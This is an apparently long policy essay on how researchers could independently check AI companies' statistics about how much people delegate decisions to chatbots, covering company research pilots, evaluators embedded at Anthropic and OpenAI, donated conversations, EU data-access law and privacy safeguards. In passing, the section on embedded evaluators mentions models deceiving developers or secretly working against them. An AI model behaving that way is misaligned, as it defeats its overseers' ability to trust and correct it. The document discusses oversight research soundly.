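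The pilot's sample is far larger than METR's own, but METR could check less of it. For its own sample, METR asked several of its staff how much faster Claude Code had made them, and all their answers were below the model's estimate. It couldn't ask the people behind the pilot's 250,000 conversations. METR had also counted each ten-minute window only once when someone had several sessions open, which would be hard to do with a tool that answers questions about one conversation at a time.

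Time saved doesn't measure how many decisions people delegate, since a developer who approves every design choice can save as much time as one who leaves them all to Claude. But researchers could adapt METR's comparison across a model release to test whether people let Claude make more of the design choices in the weeks after an upgrade. They would have to compare similar tasks, because people also give a better model harder ones.

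### Limits that Anthropic could change

Some of the pilot's limits would apply to any study of this kind. The conversations don't record what people did afterwards, and most people who talk to Claude haven't agreed to let a researcher read what they wrote. Unless they do, outside researchers can't compare a label with the conversation it describes.

Anthropic could still give outsiders more ways to test the labels. A research group could write a few thousand conversations in which it knows who made the decision, mix in real ones from Claude users who have consented, and have Anthropic run the classifier on all of them. This would not expose anyone's private chats. Anthropic already tests its own measures on conversations that users have submitted with feedback, while the pilot's partners had only WildChat to work with.

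The lack of data on change over time is partly a choice too. Each group got one sample from one period, so none of them could follow the same people from month to month. Anthropic has a good privacy reason for drawing a separate sample for each study, which is that combining several studies then doesn't help anyone identify a user. It says it would reconsider its safeguards if it supported research over time. But such a study could output a single number, such as the share of accounts that asked for more recommendations in June than in January. That would reveal far less about any one person than a cluster description does.

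Leaving out business customers is harder to judge. Their contracts may forbid this use of their data, and descriptions of their chats could expose trade secrets. But some might agree if asked, and a study of 50 such companies would cover a kind of delegation that none of the three groups could see.

Anthropic also kept the final decision about which data to share. It seems to have used this power sparingly, but its right to protect confidential information could matter more in a study of delegation, because that would require data on the volume of work in each product, which Anthropic might well consider confidential.

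The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that wants better data on AI's psychological effects, has a more general objection to such partnerships. Researchers need inside contacts even to ask for one, and they may hesitate to publish unflattering findings if they hope for access again. The contracts in Anthropic's pilot address part of this by protecting publication, but they can't ensure that researchers will be invited back. It would help more if a committee outside the company chose the projects.

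### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies since autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to outsiders, who report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

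These evaluators mostly don't study customers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power used for training, staffing, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica's list doesn't include customer usage data.

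Employee-level access wouldn't necessarily include conversations, because only a small number of Anthropic's employees are allowed to open them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should see. Usage data could still become part of their work.

Four assessors signed agreements with OpenAI in November, including METR and Apollo Research, a lab that tests whether models deceive their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns the risk that models secretly work against their developers, rather than everyday delegation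 such as a manager accepting a chatbot's choice of timber.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The first minimum standards, due a month later, are for the companies' internal controls. Auditors could check usage statistics as part of those controls, but the accord doesn't guarantee that they will.

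Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to catch selective publication, because they could see the figures that the company left out. Apollo's proposed method, in which the developer states a safety claim and evaluators look for evidence that it is false, would also work well for usage data. The company might claim that users aren't leaving more decisions to its model than a year ago. Evaluators could then examine the sampling code and the labels, and ask what the company had measured but not published.

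METR's assessment also shows how a company can be open about withholding information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. But METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the removed evidence, but they know where it is missing. Usage statistics would be easier to trust if companies attached a similar table.

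### Conversations that users donate

People can also donate their own conversations to researchers. Members of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics argued for this in *Beyond Red Teaming*, published in Tech Policy Press in autumn 2023, when much of the policy debate concerned red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. They pointed out that red teaming shows what a system can be made to do but reveals very little about how ordinary people use it. They asked AI companies to make donation easy, with simple downloads or a direct connection to approved researchers.

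The NYU researchers argued that donation raises fewer privacy problems for chatbots than for social media. Donors who share a Facebook feed also share their friends' posts, but a chat has only one human participant. That person may still have typed in a lot about other people. The researchers also argued that donation would serve the companies' interests, because without data on normal use, most public evidence about chatbots would come from people trying to make them fail.

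Researchers can collect donated data without the company's help, for example through a browser extension that copies what the user sees. The NYU researchers warned that such tools are hard to build, barely work on phones and may get the researcher sued. Facebook had shut down one of them, the NYU Ad Observer, which collected political ads from volunteers, even though the volunteers had consented. Nicholas recounts that Facebook justified the shutdown partly with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, and that the commission replied that the order didn't require it.

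Nicholas wanted companies to offer a connection through which users could share their chats with vetted researchers and withdraw them at any time. In 2024 no major AI company did, and he found that ChatGPT was the only major chatbot that let users download their chats. Claude has since added this option. Researchers have built their own collections of chats, such as those behind the AI Observatory. But the Center for Humane Technology still describes a safe way to donate chats "at the push of a button" as something to be built.

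Donation lets outsiders verify far more about each conversation than the other voluntary routes do. Researchers can read the chat, run a company's published classifier on it, and see where the label is wrong. They can also ask the donor what happened next. If the purchasing manager donated two years of chats along with their employer's order book, a researcher could count how often the manager ordered from the supplier the chatbot recommended, and ask whether the manager had looked at another offer first.

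The weakness of donated conversations is that donors may differ from everyone else, as the NYU researchers acknowledged. For example, someone who has stopped checking the chatbot's work may be reluctant to share their conversations with a stranger. A bigger sample doesn't fix this. About 900 randomly chosen conversations, each from a different person, would be enough to estimate a share of 10% to within two percentage points. But if donors let AI decide in 10% of conversations and non-donors in 30%, a million donated conversations would still give an estimate of 10%.

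Donated chats are therefore more useful for checking a company's labels than for checking its percentages. They are also better suited to following the same people over time, which the Center for Humane Technology considers essential.

### Access required by law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). A researcher applies to a national regulator and must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the study's funding and be able to keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the company has to provide the data. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then suggest an alternative. The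 detailed rules for this kind of access took effect in October 2025.

When the NYU researchers wrote in 2023, no generative AI company was big enough for the duty to apply. ChatGPT now is. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. But the European Commission must formally designate a service before the duty applies, and in early 2026 it was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

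Designation wouldn't necessarily give researchers access to data from all of ChatGPT. The Commission might designate only the search feature, in which case a request for help with a contract could fall outside the law. Nicholas also notes that a conversation with a chatbot might count as private communication, which Article 40 excludes.

The research must also help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. A study of whether people let ChatGPT decide how they vote or whether they see a doctor would probably qualify. It would be harder to argue that a furniture company's choice of timber supplier is a systemic risk, even though the gradual disempowerment argument is about millions of such choices added together.

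Even so, under Article 40 a regulator, rather than the company, would approve the research question, and the company would need a specific reason to object. Researchers could request figures that the company had chosen not to publish.

The US has no equivalent law. Members of Congress have proposed several, including the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which mainly covers social media. The NYU researchers noted in 2023 that the bill had made little progress since its release two years earlier.

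In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced another US proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The original bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled. New York state has asked a narrower question since March 2025, when it added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a cause.

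Employers' reports of layoffs caused by AI would provide evidence that AI companies don't have. But employers may not know whether AI caused a layoff, and they have reasons to name another cause. The reports would also miss delegation that doesn't lead to job losses. If a law already required quarterly reports, adding a question about who makes certain decisions would cost little.

### Privacy, trade secrets and who should hold the data

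The privacy objection is strongest when whole conversations are shared. Nicholas notes that people use chatbots for therapy, medical advice and sexual content, and that employees paste in confidential business data. If users feared strangers might read their chats, some would stop asking about things they need help with.

Companies also have a legitimate worry that competitors could use their chatbots' conversations to train rival models. Nicholas describes how researchers at Berkeley trained a model for about $300 on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. In the researchers' own test, GPT-4 rated the model's answers roughly 90% as good as ChatGPT's. A competitor with millions of ChatGPT's answers could presumably do much better. But this worry applies to full transcripts, since a competitor couldn't train a chatbot on a summary statistic such as the fact that 12% of conversations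 involved choosing a supplier.

Fear of embarrassment is a weaker reason to withhold usage data. A company that says its products leave people in charge can't reasonably claim a right to hide evidence about whether that is true.

Secure data rooms, like the one OpenAI used to link ChatGPT use with users' occupations, address much of the privacy objection. They protect people less well if researchers can read the text, because researchers may remember what they read after their access ends.

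Differential privacy works well for counts, but each additional study of the same data weakens it. If 50 groups each ran a query with an ε of 0.1 on the same conversations, the total ε would be 5, and including a given conversation could change the probability of a result by a factor of almost 150, instead of 1.1 for a single query. Drawing a separate sample for each group, as Anthropic did, largely avoids this because a conversation that appears in only one sample keeps the stronger guarantee. A person with many conversations could still appear in several samples and have weaker protection.

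A national statistical agency could hold the data instead. Such agencies already hold confidential tax and business records. The US Census Bureau runs secure centers where approved researchers can analyze these records, and staff check the results before researchers can take them out. An agency could also add up figures from several companies, so the total would still include work that people moved from one company's product to another's.

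Pooling would also protect trade secrets if enough companies took part. If only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. With four, each company could work out only the combined figure for the other three.

Many people would trust a government with their chats even less than they trust an AI company. Chat logs would be very useful to the police or to a government that wanted to find its critics, and a future parliament could loosen the rules that protect the logs. This is a strong reason not to build a central archive.

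The Center for Humane Technology points to Sentinel, a US Food and Drug Administration drug-safety system that works without a central archive. Hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send in a question and get back only the answers. Similarly, a statistical agency could write one question about who made the decision, send it to all the AI companies it works with and publish the combined result.

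The companies would still run the analysis on their own computers, as Facebook did when it left out half of its US users. The agency would therefore need legal power to inspect the code, check how each company drew its sample, and test the classifier on conversations that users had agreed to let people read.
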